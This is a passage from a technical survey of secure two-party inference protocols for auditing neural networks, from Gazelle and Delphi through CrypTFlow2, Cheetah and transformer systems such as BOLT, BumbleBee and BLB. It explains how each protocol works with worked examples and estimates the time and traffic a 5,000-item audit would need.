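| Total traffic | 9.3 GB | 1.2 GB | 7.5 times |

The paper highlights the twentyfold gain in online time. The speedup in an audit is larger because Gazelle's preprocessing for each item covers only the garbled circuits, not the linear layers. The owner also prepares its weights once per network, but this adds little to the total time for thousands of items. A test of 5,000 images takes 18 hours instead of a month. Traffic falls by less than the online figure suggests, and 5,000 images still require 6.2 terabytes, which take almost six days to transfer over a 100-megabit connection.

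Gazelle is also fast on the small squaring network from CryptoNets, where batching used to give the older system an advantage in audits. Gazelle takes 0.03 seconds and transfers half a megabyte per image, so a test of 5,000 images takes two and a half minutes and transfers 2.5 gigabytes. CryptoNets takes about ten minutes for the same test but transfers only 0.74 gigabytes.

The Gazelle paper briefly considers a case close to an audit, in which a buyer only wants to try a network before paying for it. Like the MiniONN paper, it suggests limiting the number of queries to make the model harder to copy, which Juvekar and colleagues think is practical in this case. They also observe that a thief with few queries could just ask an expert to label the same images. An auditor already has the correct labels, so class predictions on the test items would be of fairly little extra help in copying the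 model. Raw scores would help more, and Gazelle returns the output of the final layer.

### Delphi's division of the work

In Gazelle, the auditor still waits while the owner multiplies and rotates ciphertexts. Delphi avoids this wait by returning to MiniONN's masked linear layer, which needs encryption only in preprocessing. In Delphi, the auditor encrypts its random mask and the owner multiplies the encrypted mask by the weights, whereas in MiniONN the auditor computed on encrypted weights.

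Online, the owner only multiplies the masked input by its weights and adds a random vector from preprocessing, so the linear layer needs no ciphertexts or rotations. For the four-by-four matrix above, this takes 16 multiplications of ordinary numbers, as many as on readable data, plus four extra additions. The owner also sends the garbled circuits ahead of time, so the online step for each ReLU only involves sending the keys for the owner's share, evaluating the circuit and returning the output.

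Mishra and colleagues report that Delphi returns an answer 22 times faster than the best earlier system. This speedup comes from both the new protocol and a second technique, which replaces some of the ReLUs.

*CryptoNite* (Garimella, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured the protocol without such replacements, including the preprocessing. For a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the online phase took 9.4 seconds. The preprocessing took more than ten times as long and required the client to store 5.3 gigabytes, nearly all of it garbled circuits. The parties can use each circuit only once, so the next image needs another 5.3 gigabytes. Homomorphic encryption accounts for most of the computing time and garbled circuits for most of the traffic.

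### Who pays for preprocessing

Doing work in advance helps a customer who sends photographs only occasionally and whose device is idle in between. *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference* (Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2022) simulated a stream of requests instead of a single one. Preprocessing one image for an 18-layer network on TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs, took 1,808 seconds. With one request every half hour, no idle time is left for preprocessing, and each request incurs the full delay.

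In an audit, all the requests are available at the start, so preprocessing counts toward the total time. Counting only online time, 5,000 images on the 32-layer network would take 13 hours. With preprocessing, the same test takes at least six days and 26 terabytes of garbled circuits. For the TinyImageNet network, preprocessing alone would take 105 days if the images were handled one at a time. These measurements assume a client like a smartphone, and an auditor with servers would do better. The parties can also spread the work over many machines, because items and layers can be preprocessed independently. Garimella and colleagues made the homomorphic part 9.7 times faster by running all the layers at once. Running work in parallel shortens the audit but doesn't reduce the computation or traffic that somebody has to pay for.

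They also propose letting the client prepare the garbled circuits, so that the server stores them. This helps a phone with little free space. It matters much less between two organisations with plenty of disk space, and the circuits still have to cross the network.

Preprocessing can help an auditor who chooses each question after seeing the last answer, because the wait for each answer then limits the pace of the whole session. The auditor could do the preprocessing for a few hundred questions overnight. The owner must keep the weights fixed in the meantime because the encrypted products depend on them, though the garbled circuits depend only on the network's architecture.

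An audit benefits far more from work the parties do once and reuse than from work they repeat for every item. The transformer system Nimbus sends its encrypted weights once. Li and colleagues calculate that, counting this initial transfer, Nimbus overtakes its closest competitor after about three queries and reaches its full advantage after about 40. A test with thousands of items is well past that point. Delphi has to repeat its preprocessing for every item, because each one uses up new random vectors and circuits.

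### Replacing activations changes the model

Delphi's other technique is a planner, a program that searches for a version of the owner's network in which quadratic polynomials replace as many ReLUs as possible. The owner sets a minimum accuracy, and the planner trains candidate networks and rejects any that fall below it. The planner keeps some ReLUs because replacing all of them would ruin a deep network, as the experiments with squaring showed.

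In Gazelle's measurements, 2,048 squarings took 1.9 milliseconds and 0.09 megabytes, including preprocessing, while 1,000 ReLUs took 104 milliseconds and 7.1 megabytes. Per activation, squaring took less than a hundredth of the time and traffic. But replacing ReLUs with squarings in Delphi leaves the encrypted matrix products, which take up most of the computing time. In *CryptoNite*, Garimella and colleagues found that many published methods for reducing ReLUs gave little benefit over the whole process, and that some made the average wait longer. An auditor who accepts quadratic activations may therefore save a lot of traffic but little time.

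The drawback is that the auditor is again testing a substitute for the original model, as with CryptoNets, and the accuracy floor limits only the drop in overall accuracy. If 105 of 5,000 answers change from right to wrong and 100 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, although 205 answers are different. Those changes could fall mostly on one group of people, which would distort a fairness audit while barely changing overall accuracy.

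Later work on language models gives an idea of how much polynomial approximations can lower a model's scores. Li and colleagues tested MPCFormer, which replaces GELU, the smooth activation function in many transformers, with x²/8 + x/4 + 1/2. This is close to GELU for an input of 1 (0.875 instead of 0.84) but far off for −10 (10.5 instead of practically zero). MPCFormer also simplifies softmax and retrains the model to compensate. Its scores still fell by 2.3 points on average over eight language tasks, and by 5.9 points on one that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. Nimbus uses separate polynomials for different input ranges and loses 0.6 points without retraining, or 0.08 with it.

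The small loss of accuracy may be larger in an audit, because Nimbus fits its polynomials most closely to the values that are common in a sample of training text and accepts larger errors on rare ones. Auditors often look for failures on unusual inputs, which are probably more likely to produce rare values.

A planner also gives a dishonest owner some freedom, because many networks may meet the same accuracy floor. The owner could submit whichever one looks best on the property the auditor plans to measure, and the protocol wouldn't reveal this even if the owner followed it exactly. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) notes that hybrid designs of this type assume both parties follow the protocol.

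If the owner sells the approximated network to its customers, the auditor can accept it, because that network is the product. Otherwise the owner could run both the original and approximated networks on public data and report how often they disagree, but agreement on public data doesn't guarantee agreement on the hidden test items. It is safer for the auditor to refuse the replacements and accept the extra time the ReLUs take. Gazelle makes this practical for a network the size of MiniONN's, taking 18 hours for 5,000 images on a fast connection.

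## How CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah reached full-size image classifiers

The network that Gazelle ran in 13 seconds sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten classes. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, sorts 224-by-224-pixel photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand classes. It applies ReLU about 9 million times per image, 52 times as often as the smaller network. With garbled circuits, those ReLUs alone require 39 to 84 gibibytes of traffic, depending on the kind of arithmetic (a gibibyte is 7% more than a gigabyte).

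*CrypTFlow* (2019) had already run full-size image classifiers in about 30 seconds, but it needed a third party that colludes with neither of the others. In *CrypTFlow2*, Rathee, Rathee and colleagues (2020) call that assumption untenable and use only two parties. They replace garbled circuits with a comparison protocol built on oblivious transfer. In *Cheetah*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) then reduced the traffic by a further factor of 13. Both two-party systems assume semi-honest parties.

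### Comparing numbers block by block

Suppose the owner holds 39, the auditor holds 45, and they want to know whether the owner's number is smaller. Each party should end up with one share of a bit, and the XOR of the two shares (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) is the answer. In binary, the numbers are 00100111 and 00101101. Each party cuts its number into four two-bit blocks, giving 0, 2, 1, 3 for the owner and 0, 2, 3, 1 for the auditor.

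In the third block, the owner has 1 and the auditor has 3. The owner draws a random bit, say 1, and keeps it as its share. It then writes one message for each value the auditor's block could have. The answers to "is 1 smaller?" for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and XOR with the random bit turns them into 1, 1, 0 and 0. The auditor uses oblivious transfer, which works with four messages as well as with two, to read the last message, 0, without revealing its choice. The shares 1 and 0 differ, so the owner's block is smaller. The auditor can't tell this from its 0 because it doesn't know the random bit. A second bit in each message gives the two parties shares of whether the blocks are equal in the same way.

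| Block | Owner | Auditor | Owner's smaller? | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | not needed |

The last two columns exist only as shares, so neither party sees them. The parties combine them using the fact that one number is smaller than another if its upper part is smaller, or if the upper parts are equal and its lower part is smaller. For blocks 1 and 2 this gives 0 XOR (1 AND 0) = 0, and the two numbers are equal in both blocks. For blocks 3 and 4 it gives 1 XOR (0 AND 0) = 1. Joining the two halves gives 0 XOR (1 AND 1) = 1, so 39 is smaller than 45. XOR needs no communication, and each AND uses a one-bit version of the multiplication triple.

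Comparing two 32-bit numbers this way takes 3,844 bits of traffic with four-bit blocks, while a garbled circuit takes 16,384. Seven-bit blocks would lower the traffic to 2,930 bits, but the owner would have to prepare 128 messages per block instead of 16. Rathee and colleagues found four-bit blocks faster overall. The tree takes five rounds of messages, while a garbled circuit takes two. The extra rounds matter little in a large layer because the parties run all its comparisons at the same time.

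### One comparison and one selection

ReLU depends on the sign of a number that neither party knows. In eight-bit arithmetic, sums wrap around at 256, and the numbers from 128 to 255, whose top bit is 1, stand for negatives. Suppose the hidden number is 5, with 216 as the owner's share and 45 as the auditor's. The top bits of the shares are 1 and 0, and the remaining bits are worth 88 and 45. The top bit of the sum is the XOR of the shares' top bits and the carry from the remaining bits. The carry is 1 if 88 + 45 is at least 128, or equivalently if 127 − 88 is smaller than 45. The owner can work out 127 − 88 = 39 alone, so the parties only need the comparison above to check whether 39 is smaller than 45. It is, so the carry is 1. The top bit is therefore 1 XOR 0 XOR 1 = 0, and the hidden number isn't negative.

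The parties now hold shares of a bit that means "keep", say 0 for the owner and 1 for the auditor. The owner draws a random 100 and offers two messages, −100 and 216 − 100 = 116. The auditor uses its bit, 1, to select the second message, 116. In the other direction, the auditor draws a random 30 and offers 45 − 30 = 15 and −30, in that order because its bit is 1. The owner uses its bit, 0, to select the first message, 15. The owner's new share is 100 + 15 = 115 and the auditor's is 30 + 116 = 146, which add up to 261, or 5 modulo 256. If the number had been negative, the selected messages would have been −100 and −30, and the new shares would have added up to zero.

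A 32-bit ReLU takes as little as 3,298 bits of communication, about a tenth of what a garbled circuit needs. Max pooling and picking the highest final score apply the same two steps to the difference between two values.

Rathee and colleagues claim a 20- to 30-fold speedup over Delphi on the small networks of earlier work, but this applies only to the activations. On MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, the time for activations fell from 30.2 seconds to 1.0, while the linear layers still took 10.7 seconds, so the total fell from 40.9 seconds to 11.7. That is only slightly faster than Gazelle's 12.9 seconds, which was measured on different machines. Total traffic fell tenfold, to 0.3 gibibytes per image.

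### Cutting off digits exactly

After multiplying fixed-point numbers, the parties must cut off the surplus digits. The fastest way is for each party to cut its own share and round down. In this decimal example, numbers wrap around at 10,000, those from 5,000 up represent negatives, and the hidden number is 1,250. Cutting two digits should leave 12.

| Shares | Read as signed numbers | After cutting | Sum |
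|---|---|---|---|
| 4,170 and 7,080 | 4,170 and −2,920 | 41 and −30 | 11 |
| 5,600 and 5,650 | −4,400 and −4,350 | −44 and −44 | −88 |

In the first row, the discarded digits, 70 and 80, add up to more than 100, and the carry is lost. In the second row, both shares are negative although the hidden number is positive, and the result is useless. This second error is rare when the hidden numbers are small compared with the wrap-around point, which is why CrypTFlow used 64-bit numbers. But a large network needs millions of truncations, and the chance of at least one such error grows with their number.

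CrypTFlow2 corrects both errors, using the sign of the hidden number and a comparison of the discarded digits. Cutting 12 bits from a 32-bit number this way takes 4,310 bits of traffic, more than the ReLU itself. The extra traffic is partly offset because ResNet-50 needs only 37-bit numbers when there are no rare large errors to guard against. The software also postpones the cut until after the ReLU where it can, since the parties then know that the number isn't negative and can skip one comparison.

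The protocol's output therefore matches, bit for bit, what the fixed-point model computes outside the protocol. If the two sides later dispute an answer and the auditor reveals that test item, the owner can rerun the model on it and must get the same result. The fixed-point version of ResNet-50 classifies 76.45% of images correctly, compared with 76.47% for the original. CrypTFlow2 also accepts ordinary TensorFlow code, and *Efficient ML Models for Practical Secure Inference* (2022) lists it as the only such push-button tool that needs no trust assumptions beyond the two parties. However, the auditor learns the number of bits and the position of the decimal point. The software tunes both to the model, so they reveal a little about the weights.

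### ResNet-50 in nine minutes

CrypTFlow2 can run the linear layers with either oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption. Rathee and colleagues tested both on four-core machines, first over a connection within western Europe at 377 megabytes per second, then over one between western Europe and the eastern United States at 40 megabytes per second. The test figures are for classifying one image with ResNet-50.

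| Linear layers | Local network | Wide-area network | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer | 619 s | 3,612 s | 371 GiB |
| Homomorphic encryption | 546 s | 936 s | 32 GiB |

With homomorphic encryption, the ReLUs took 28 of the 546 seconds on the local network. The same ReLUs would have taken 268 seconds with garbled circuits. The encrypted convolutions, with their many rotations, now took the most computing time. A test of 5,000 images, processed one after another, would still take 32 days on the local network and 54 days across the Atlantic.

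### A dot product in one coefficient

Ciphertexts in these schemes encrypt polynomials. Gazelle encodes its numbers so that multiplying two polynomials multiplies the numbers slot by slot, and it then needs rotations to add up the slots. Cheetah instead uses the numbers directly as coefficients.

Take the input (7, 5, 4) and the weights (2, 3, 6), whose dot product is 14 + 15 + 24 = 53. The auditor encrypts 7 + 5X + 4X². The owner writes its weights in reverse order, as 6 + 3X + 2X², and multiplies:

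(7 + 5X + 4X²)(6 + 3X + 2X²) = 42 + 51X + 53X² + 22X³ + 8X⁴.

The coefficient of X² is the dot product. Multiplying polynomials adds up all the terms with the same power of X, and the reversed order gives 7·2, 5·3 and 4·6 the same power. One multiplication therefore computes the dot product without the rotations that slowed Gazelle down.

Polynomial multiplication suits convolutions even better. Sliding the filter (2, 3) along the same input, (7, 5, 4), gives 7·2 + 5·3 = 29 and 5·2 + 4·3 = 22. The product of 7 + 5X + 4X² and 3 + 2X is 21 + 29X + 22X² + 8X³, which contains both outputs as the coefficients of X and X².

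The new encoding also reduces the communication needed for activations. Gazelle's slots work only if the arithmetic wraps around at a suitable prime, and a 32-bit ReLU then requires sending at least 5,288 bits. The new encoding uses coefficients, which also work with powers of two, where the same ReLU requires 3,298 bits.

The owner has to hide the leftover coefficients from the auditor. The 42 in the first product, for example, is 7·6, so an auditor who could read it would learn a weight. The leftovers also take up room in the ciphertexts that the owner sends back. This overhead is small for convolutions, where many coefficients are useful, but larger for the matrix products in language models.

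### Silent transfers and a tolerated error

For large models, the total amount of data exchanged determines how efficient secure inference is, according to *Efficient ML Models for Practical Secure Inference*. In CrypTFlow2, much of this data is overhead from oblivious transfer. Every transfer adds a fixed overhead of at least 128 bits, even if the messages are single bits. In the formula for a comparison's traffic, this overhead makes up about nine-tenths of the total.

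Cheetah uses silent oblivious transfer to avoid almost all of this extra communication. The parties start with a small number of completed transfers of random messages. Each party then uses a public procedure to expand its half of them into millions of new transfers without sending anything. The procedure alone would be easy to reverse, so the parties also make random changes in a few secret places, which takes little communication. To use one of the new transfers, they send a correction of about one bit along with the masked messages. Security depends on a further assumption, learning parity with noise, which is related to learning with errors but works on bits.

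Cheetah also saves work in truncation. It corrects the large error, the −88 in the example, but accepts 11 in place of 12, so it can skip the comparison of the discarded digits. With the 12 fractional bits that CrypTFlow2 uses for ResNet-50, the last bit is worth about 0.0002. Rathee and colleagues had warned that such errors can accumulate until the secure result differs from the plain one. Cheetah relies on image classifiers tolerating them, which is plausible because trained networks tolerate much coarser rounding. The error depends on the random shares, so an audit would not be exactly reproducible, and an image on which two classes nearly tie could get different answers in two runs. An accuracy score over thousands of images would barely change, but a dispute over a single image would be harder to settle.

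On a wide-area network, Cheetah classifies an image with ResNet-50 in less than two and a half minutes, with 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. Huang and colleagues report that this is 5.6 times as fast as CrypTFlow2, with 12.9 times less traffic. These ratios imply that CrypTFlow2 needed up to 14 minutes and about 30 gigabytes in their tests, which roughly matches its own paper. Cheetah should be faster on a local network, but even two and a half minutes is 3.6 times as fast as CrypTFlow2's local result, though the two papers used different machines.

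At that speed, 5,000 images take less than nine days and 11.5 terabytes on one pair of machines.

### From images to language

After Cheetah, an auditor could test the ordinary image classifier that the owner sells instead of a smaller or retrained substitute. The model kept its real ReLUs and lost almost no accuracy to rounding. Researchers had already used CrypTFlow2 for a test on hospital chest X-rays.

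Lu, Huang and colleagues explain in *BumbleBee* (2025) that this toolkit handled several language-model operations badly. The first step of a language model looks up each word of the question in a table. The owner must not learn which row the auditor needs, so the lookup becomes a matrix product over the entire vocabulary. For 128 words, a vocabulary of 30,000 and 768 numbers per word, this takes 2.9 billion multiplications. Attention, the step that relates the words to each other, multiplies two matrices that both depend on the question. Neither party knows either matrix, so they must compute cross terms that don't arise when the owner knows the weights. In these large products, most coefficients in the ciphertexts Cheetah returns are not needed, and Lu and colleagues cut the traffic by 80 to 90% by packing the useful ones together.

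The activations are harder too. A ReLU takes one comparison and one selection, whereas the parties must approximate GELU's curve. This makes GELU harder even though one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, applies it about 3.9 million times, less than half as often as ResNet-50 applies ReLU. Softmax is also demanding, and layer normalisation (which rescales the values between layers) needs a reciprocal square root. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) still design separate protocols for GELU, softmax and layer normalisation.

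## Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee and the cost of one token

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Most of the papers below use BERT-base, a small language model with about 110 million parameters, for their measurements. Each list in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so a test item of 128 tokens is a matrix with 128 rows and 768 columns. This matrix passes through 12 layers of the same design.

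Each layer starts with attention. The owner's weights turn the matrix into three others, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V). Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a 128 by 128 table of scores for how much each token should draw on every other token. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to average the rows of V. In the second half of the layer, a weight matrix expands each token's list to 3,072 numbers, GELU acts on each number, and another matrix shrinks the list back to 768. Layer normalisation rescales the lists after each half.

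The parties hold Q and K only as shares, which is where the cross terms in attention come from. If Q = Q₀ + Q₁ and K = K₀ + K₁, then

Q·Kᵀ = Q₀·K₀ᵀ + Q₀·K₁ᵀ + Q₁·K₀ᵀ + Q₁·K₁ᵀ.

The owner computes the first term alone and the auditor computes the last. Each of the two middle terms needs its own encrypted matrix product.

BERT-base has 12 attention tables, or heads, in each layer, so one item of 128 tokens requires about 2.4 million exponentials for softmax. It also requires about 4.7 million GELUs.

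### Iron and BOLT

Iron, which Hao and colleagues published in 2022, was the first two-party system designed for transformers. It multiplied matrices with the coefficient encoding that Cheetah also used, and computed exponentials and divisions with general-purpose protocols from an older library. Running BERT-base on one item took 76.5 gigabytes of traffic. Li and colleagues found that in a single layer, Iron used 689 megabytes for softmax and 284 for GELU, compared with 278 for multiplying by the weight matrices.

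BOLT (Pang and colleagues, 2024) returned to Gazelle's slots and reduced the number of rotations. Suppose a matrix product needs 16 versions of an encrypted vector, the original and 15 shifted copies. The diagonal method makes the copies with 15 rotations. BOLT rotates the vector by one, two and three places, and uses these three copies and the original to build four partial sums. It then rotates three of the sums by four, eight and twelve places and adds all four together. This takes six rotations in total. The owner shifts its weights beforehand to compensate for the changed order, which takes almost no computation.

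For attention, BOLT multiplies two encrypted matrices directly. This adds a lot of error, but the parties soon convert the result to shares. The conversion clears the error without the slow refreshing that fully encrypted systems need (*A Survey on Private Transformer Inference*, 2024).

BOLT still needed 59.6 gigabytes for the same BERT-base item, only about a fifth less than Iron. One reason is that its slots require arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, while its comparisons use arithmetic that wraps around at a power of two, so the parties have to keep converting their shares between the two throughout the model.

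### Packing the useful coefficients

BumbleBee, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses powers of two throughout and so avoids these conversions. It keeps Cheetah's encoding but packs the useful coefficients together before the owner returns them. For the product of a 16 × 768 matrix and a 768 × 3,072 matrix, packing reduces the traffic from about 25 megabytes to 2.9.

An example with two small results shows how the packing works. In both, only the coefficients of 1 and X² are useful:

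29 + 7X + 22X² + 8X³ and 31 + 5X + 14X² + 6X³.

The owner replaces X with −X in the first polynomial, which gives 29 − 7X + 22X² − 8X³. Adding this to the original cancels the odd powers and doubles the even ones, leaving 58 + 44X², and halving gives 29 + 22X². The same steps turn the second polynomial into 31 + 14X². The owner then multiplies it by X, which moves its coefficients into the gaps of the first, and adds the two:

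29 + 31X + 22X² + 14X³.

One ciphertext now holds all four useful numbers. If the useful coefficients are further apart, the owner repeats the procedure with other substitutions, each of which clears half of the remaining positions.

Substitutions under encryption are slow, like the rotations in Gazelle. An older packing method picked out the coefficients one at a time and needed so many substitutions that it often took longer than the matrix product itself. BumbleBee clears all the unwanted coefficients of a polynomial together. It also merges polynomials as it goes, so one substitution serves several of them. The table shows the effect when multiplying a 128 by 768 matrix by a 768 by 768 matrix over a local network.

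| Method | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah's encoding, no packing | 30.2 MB | 0.66 s |
| Older packing | 5.0 MB | 7.07 s |
| BumbleBee | 5.0 MB | 0.51 s |

### Curves built from polynomials

LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, uses an activation called SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Like GELU, it is almost zero for very negative inputs, almost equal to x for large positive ones, and smooth in between. BumbleBee replaces it with four pieces (coefficients rounded here):

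| Input x | Replacement for SiLU(x) |
|---|---|
| below −8 | −0.00001 |
| −8 to −4 | −0.00555x² − 0.0820x − 0.307 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.000274x⁶ − 0.0111x⁴ + 0.228x² + 0.5x + 0.00851 |
| above 4 | x − 0.00001 |

At x = 2, the third piece gives 1.761, and the true value is 1.762. The largest error is just above x = 4, where the last piece gives 4.00 instead of 3.93.

Neither party may learn which piece applies, so they evaluate both polynomials for every input, compare the input with −8, −4 and 4, and use the hidden results of the comparisons to select a value, much as CrypTFlow2 does for ReLU. The comparisons can ignore the lowest bits of the input, because neighbouring pieces nearly agree where they meet. At −4, for example, the second piece gives −0.068 and the third −0.062, while the true value is −0.072. All three comparisons involve the same hidden input, so the parties can also combine the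 comparisons' oblivious transfers into one with longer messages. For GELU, which BumbleBee handles in the same way, this cut the computing time by 35%.

Squaring a shared number takes less work than multiplying two different ones, because the square of a + b has one cross term, 2ab, while the product of two different shared numbers has two. This suits the polynomial for the middle range, since all its powers above the first are even.

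About a million GELUs take 0.40 gigabytes of traffic and 4 seconds in BumbleBee, compared with 3.85 gigabytes and 33 seconds in BOLT. BumbleBee therefore uses around 410 bytes per GELU, roughly what CrypTFlow2 used for a 32-bit ReLU. The saving in traffic comes mostly from multiplying shares with homomorphic encryption and from Cheetah's silent oblivious transfer, and very little of it comes from the tricks with the comparisons.

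To apply softmax to a row with the scores 2, 1 and −3, the parties first find the largest score and subtract it from every score, leaving 0, −1 and −5. BumbleBee then approximates the exponential of each number x by (1 + x/64)⁶⁴, which takes six squarings in a row. Any input below about −14 gives zero. The results are 1, 0.365 and 0.005, compared with exact values of 1, 0.368 and 0.007. Dividing each result by their sum gives the weights 0.730, 0.266 and 0.004, compared with 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005 for an exact softmax.

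Several earlier papers identified softmax as the bottleneck of private transformers and attributed this to division. BumbleBee traces much of the problem to the order of operations. Standard machine-learning code divides every entry by the sum of its row, but the parties can compute one reciprocal per row and multiply each entry by it. BERT-base then needs 18,432 reciprocals instead of 2.4 million divisions, and the reciprocals account for less than 1% of BumbleBee's total cost.

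### From BERT to LLaMA-7B

Lu and colleagues report the following figures for one BERT-base input of 128 tokens. They ran BOLT and BumbleBee on two cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processors and no GPUs, and took Iron's figures from the Iron paper. The first of their two networks carries 1 gigabit per second with a delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and the second carries 400 megabits per second with a delay of 4 milliseconds.

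| System | Traffic | Fast network | Slower network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 76.5 GB | about 34 min | not given |
| BOLT | 59.6 GB | 8.9 min | 16.9 min |
| BumbleBee | 6.4 GB | 2.6 min | 4.9 min |

The traffic figures are more reliable than the times. In *Breaking the Layer Barrier*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on their own machines at the same bandwidth. BOLT took 22 minutes and BumbleBee took 5, but the traffic differed from the table by less than 10%.

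BumbleBee changes the model's answers very little. Lu and colleagues ran the full protocol on public test sets, using existing models without retraining. On 277 items of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 70.04% with and without the protocol. On 1,000 items of QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 90.2%. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the score (a correlation) fell from 0.616 to 0.608. An image transformer's accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An auditor could accept errors of this size in an overall score, but would need more care when comparing small groups of test items.

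BumbleBee is also easier to apply to a commercial model. Lu and colleagues observe that Iron and BOLT run only models that their developers rebuilt by hand. BumbleBee compiles ordinary code written in JAX, a common machine-learning library, and loads the published weights.

This made it possible to run LLaMA-7B, which took 7.96 minutes and 6.27 gigabytes of communication to produce one token on the fast network. The prompt had eight tokens, fewer than almost any real test question. Producing one token for each of 5,000 such prompts, one after another, would take nearly four weeks and more than 30 terabytes of communication.

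Multiplying by weight matrices took 316 seconds of the eight minutes. SiLU took only 17 seconds but accounted for a third of the traffic, about 2.1 gigabytes. The number of SiLUs grows in proportion to prompt length, so a 128-token prompt would need about 34 gigabytes for SiLU alone. Lu and colleagues report no accuracy for LLaMA-7B, and the BERT and image models they tested for accuracy use GELU, so their results don't show how well the SiLU pieces work in a trained model.

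The embedding lookup, the model's first step, took 33 seconds out of about three minutes on GPT-2 with 128 tokens. Converting hidden token numbers into rows with a single 1, which select the right entries of the embedding table, took another 7 seconds. An auditor who knows the question can supply those rows directly and skip the conversion.

Attention requires more resources for longer questions because the score table grows with the square of the length. According to *CipherPrune* (2025), running GPT-2 with BOLT takes about 10 minutes and 60 gigabytes for 128 tokens, but about an hour and 200 gigabytes for 512.

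### Waiting for the other side

The parties often have to wait for a reply over the network before they can continue. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues count 10,509 rounds of messages for one run of BOLT. They propose an alternative, NEXUS, that keeps the whole computation encrypted and needs no such exchanges.

If every round takes 50 milliseconds, BOLT's rounds add up to

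10,509 × 0.05 s = 525 s,

or nearly nine minutes. Faster processors and more bandwidth wouldn't shorten this wait. On a local network with a delay of half a millisecond, the same rounds take about five seconds.

Measurements suggest that distance slows inference even more than the round count implies. Xu and colleagues ran BERT-base over a simulated 100-megabit connection and raised the round-trip time from 4 to 80 milliseconds. BOLT's time rose from 85 to 130 minutes. An extra 76 milliseconds for each of its 10,509 rounds would explain only about 13 of those 45 added minutes. The count may leave out some exchanges, or the longer delay may have slowed the data transfers.

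BumbleBee has fewer rounds, but network delay still slows it down. In *SecDTD*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 209 seconds for one BERT-base item with BumbleBee on a 3-gigabit-per-second network with a 0.8-millisecond delay. At 200 megabits per second and 50 milliseconds, the same item took 1,262 seconds, or 21 minutes. Sending 6.4 gigabytes at the lower speed takes less than five minutes, so most of the added time must come from the delay.

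Softmax and GELU cause most of the rounds. In one layer, Li and colleagues count 70 rounds for BumbleBee's softmax, 46 for its GELU and 8 for the products with weight matrices. Their own system, Nimbus, needs 60, 24 and 4. Nimbus also uses simpler polynomials and smaller numbers, which reduce the traffic for softmax and GELU to less than a third of BumbleBee's.

An auditor can avoid much of the waiting by running many test items in parallel, because their messages can travel together. If 5,000 items ran one after another, the nine-minute wait for each would alone add up to a month. Running 100 at a time would cut the total wait to about seven hours. The parties would need enough memory to hold 100 computations at once, and they would still have to send the same total amount of data.

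### Fewer conversions and shorter questions

Xu and colleagues report that over 80% of BumbleBee's traffic comes from converting between ciphertexts and shares and from cutting off surplus digits. Their system, BLB, avoids many of these steps by breaking each layer into smaller operations. Layer normalisation ends with a multiplication and an addition, a weight matrix follows, and GELU's polynomial begins with more multiplications. BumbleBee goes back to shares between these operations, while BLB does them all under encryption and converts only for a comparison or another operation that encryption can't handle directly.

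This takes several multiplications in a row, which made numbers grow too large in CryptoNets. BLB uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that lets the owner cut off digits without decrypting. However, longer calculations need larger ciphertexts, which are slower to process.

BLB reports a security flaw in an earlier conversion from CKKS to shares that several other systems had adopted. As in Gazelle, a random mask should hide each result from the auditor who decrypts it. In the flawed version, the owner drew uniformly random numbers but then put them through CKKS's encoding step, which turned them into masks concentrated around zero. If results can lie anywhere from 0 to 999 and the mask is nearly always between −2 and 2, an auditor who sees 702 knows that the result is about 700. The auditor could therefore learn the leading digits of products that contain the owner's weights. BLB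 draws the mask after the encoding step, so every mask value is equally likely.

BLB roughly halves BumbleBee's traffic, but it is faster only when the network is slow or the owner has a GPU. The times below are for BERT-base with 128 tokens. The first two time columns are for a local network, and the last is for a GPU on a network with 100 megabits per second of bandwidth and an 80-millisecond round trip.

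| System | Traffic | CPU, local | GPU, local | GPU, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 63.6 GB | 22.1 min | 15.5 min | 122.7 min |
| BumbleBee | 5.8 GB | 5.0 min | 4.3 min | 21.3 min |
| BLB | 3.0 GB | 6.1 min | 2.5 min | 13.2 min |

A GPU speeds up BumbleBee only a little because BumbleBee spends so much of its time on communication. BLB shifts enough work into encrypted arithmetic for a GPU to make a difference. BLB's accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original model's on four language tasks, without retraining.

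EncFormer, by Zhu and colleagues, reduces the traffic further by using a feature of CKKS that BLB does not use. Each slot can hold a complex number, so its real and imaginary parts can carry two separate values across each conversion. The paper reports 2.1 minutes for the same BERT-base item on the local network and 8.9 minutes on the distant one, but it calculated the network delays from byte and round counts instead of running the system over a network. The reported 2.2 gigabytes of traffic exclude the conversions, which add about 10%.

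Even at this speed, the protocol is roughly 30,000 times slower than the plain model, which takes 4.5 milliseconds on one GPU. EncFormer also replaces softmax, layer normalisation and GELU with simpler functions and retrains the model to suit them. On RTE its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 72.6% for a public model with the original functions. An auditor would therefore again be testing a different model from the one on sale.

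SecDTD, a method by Cai and colleagues, instead shortens the question as it passes through the model. It scores each token by how much attention it receives from the others, finds the median score under secure computation, and drops the half below it. In one test it did this three times, cutting a question from 128 tokens to 64, then 32, then 16.

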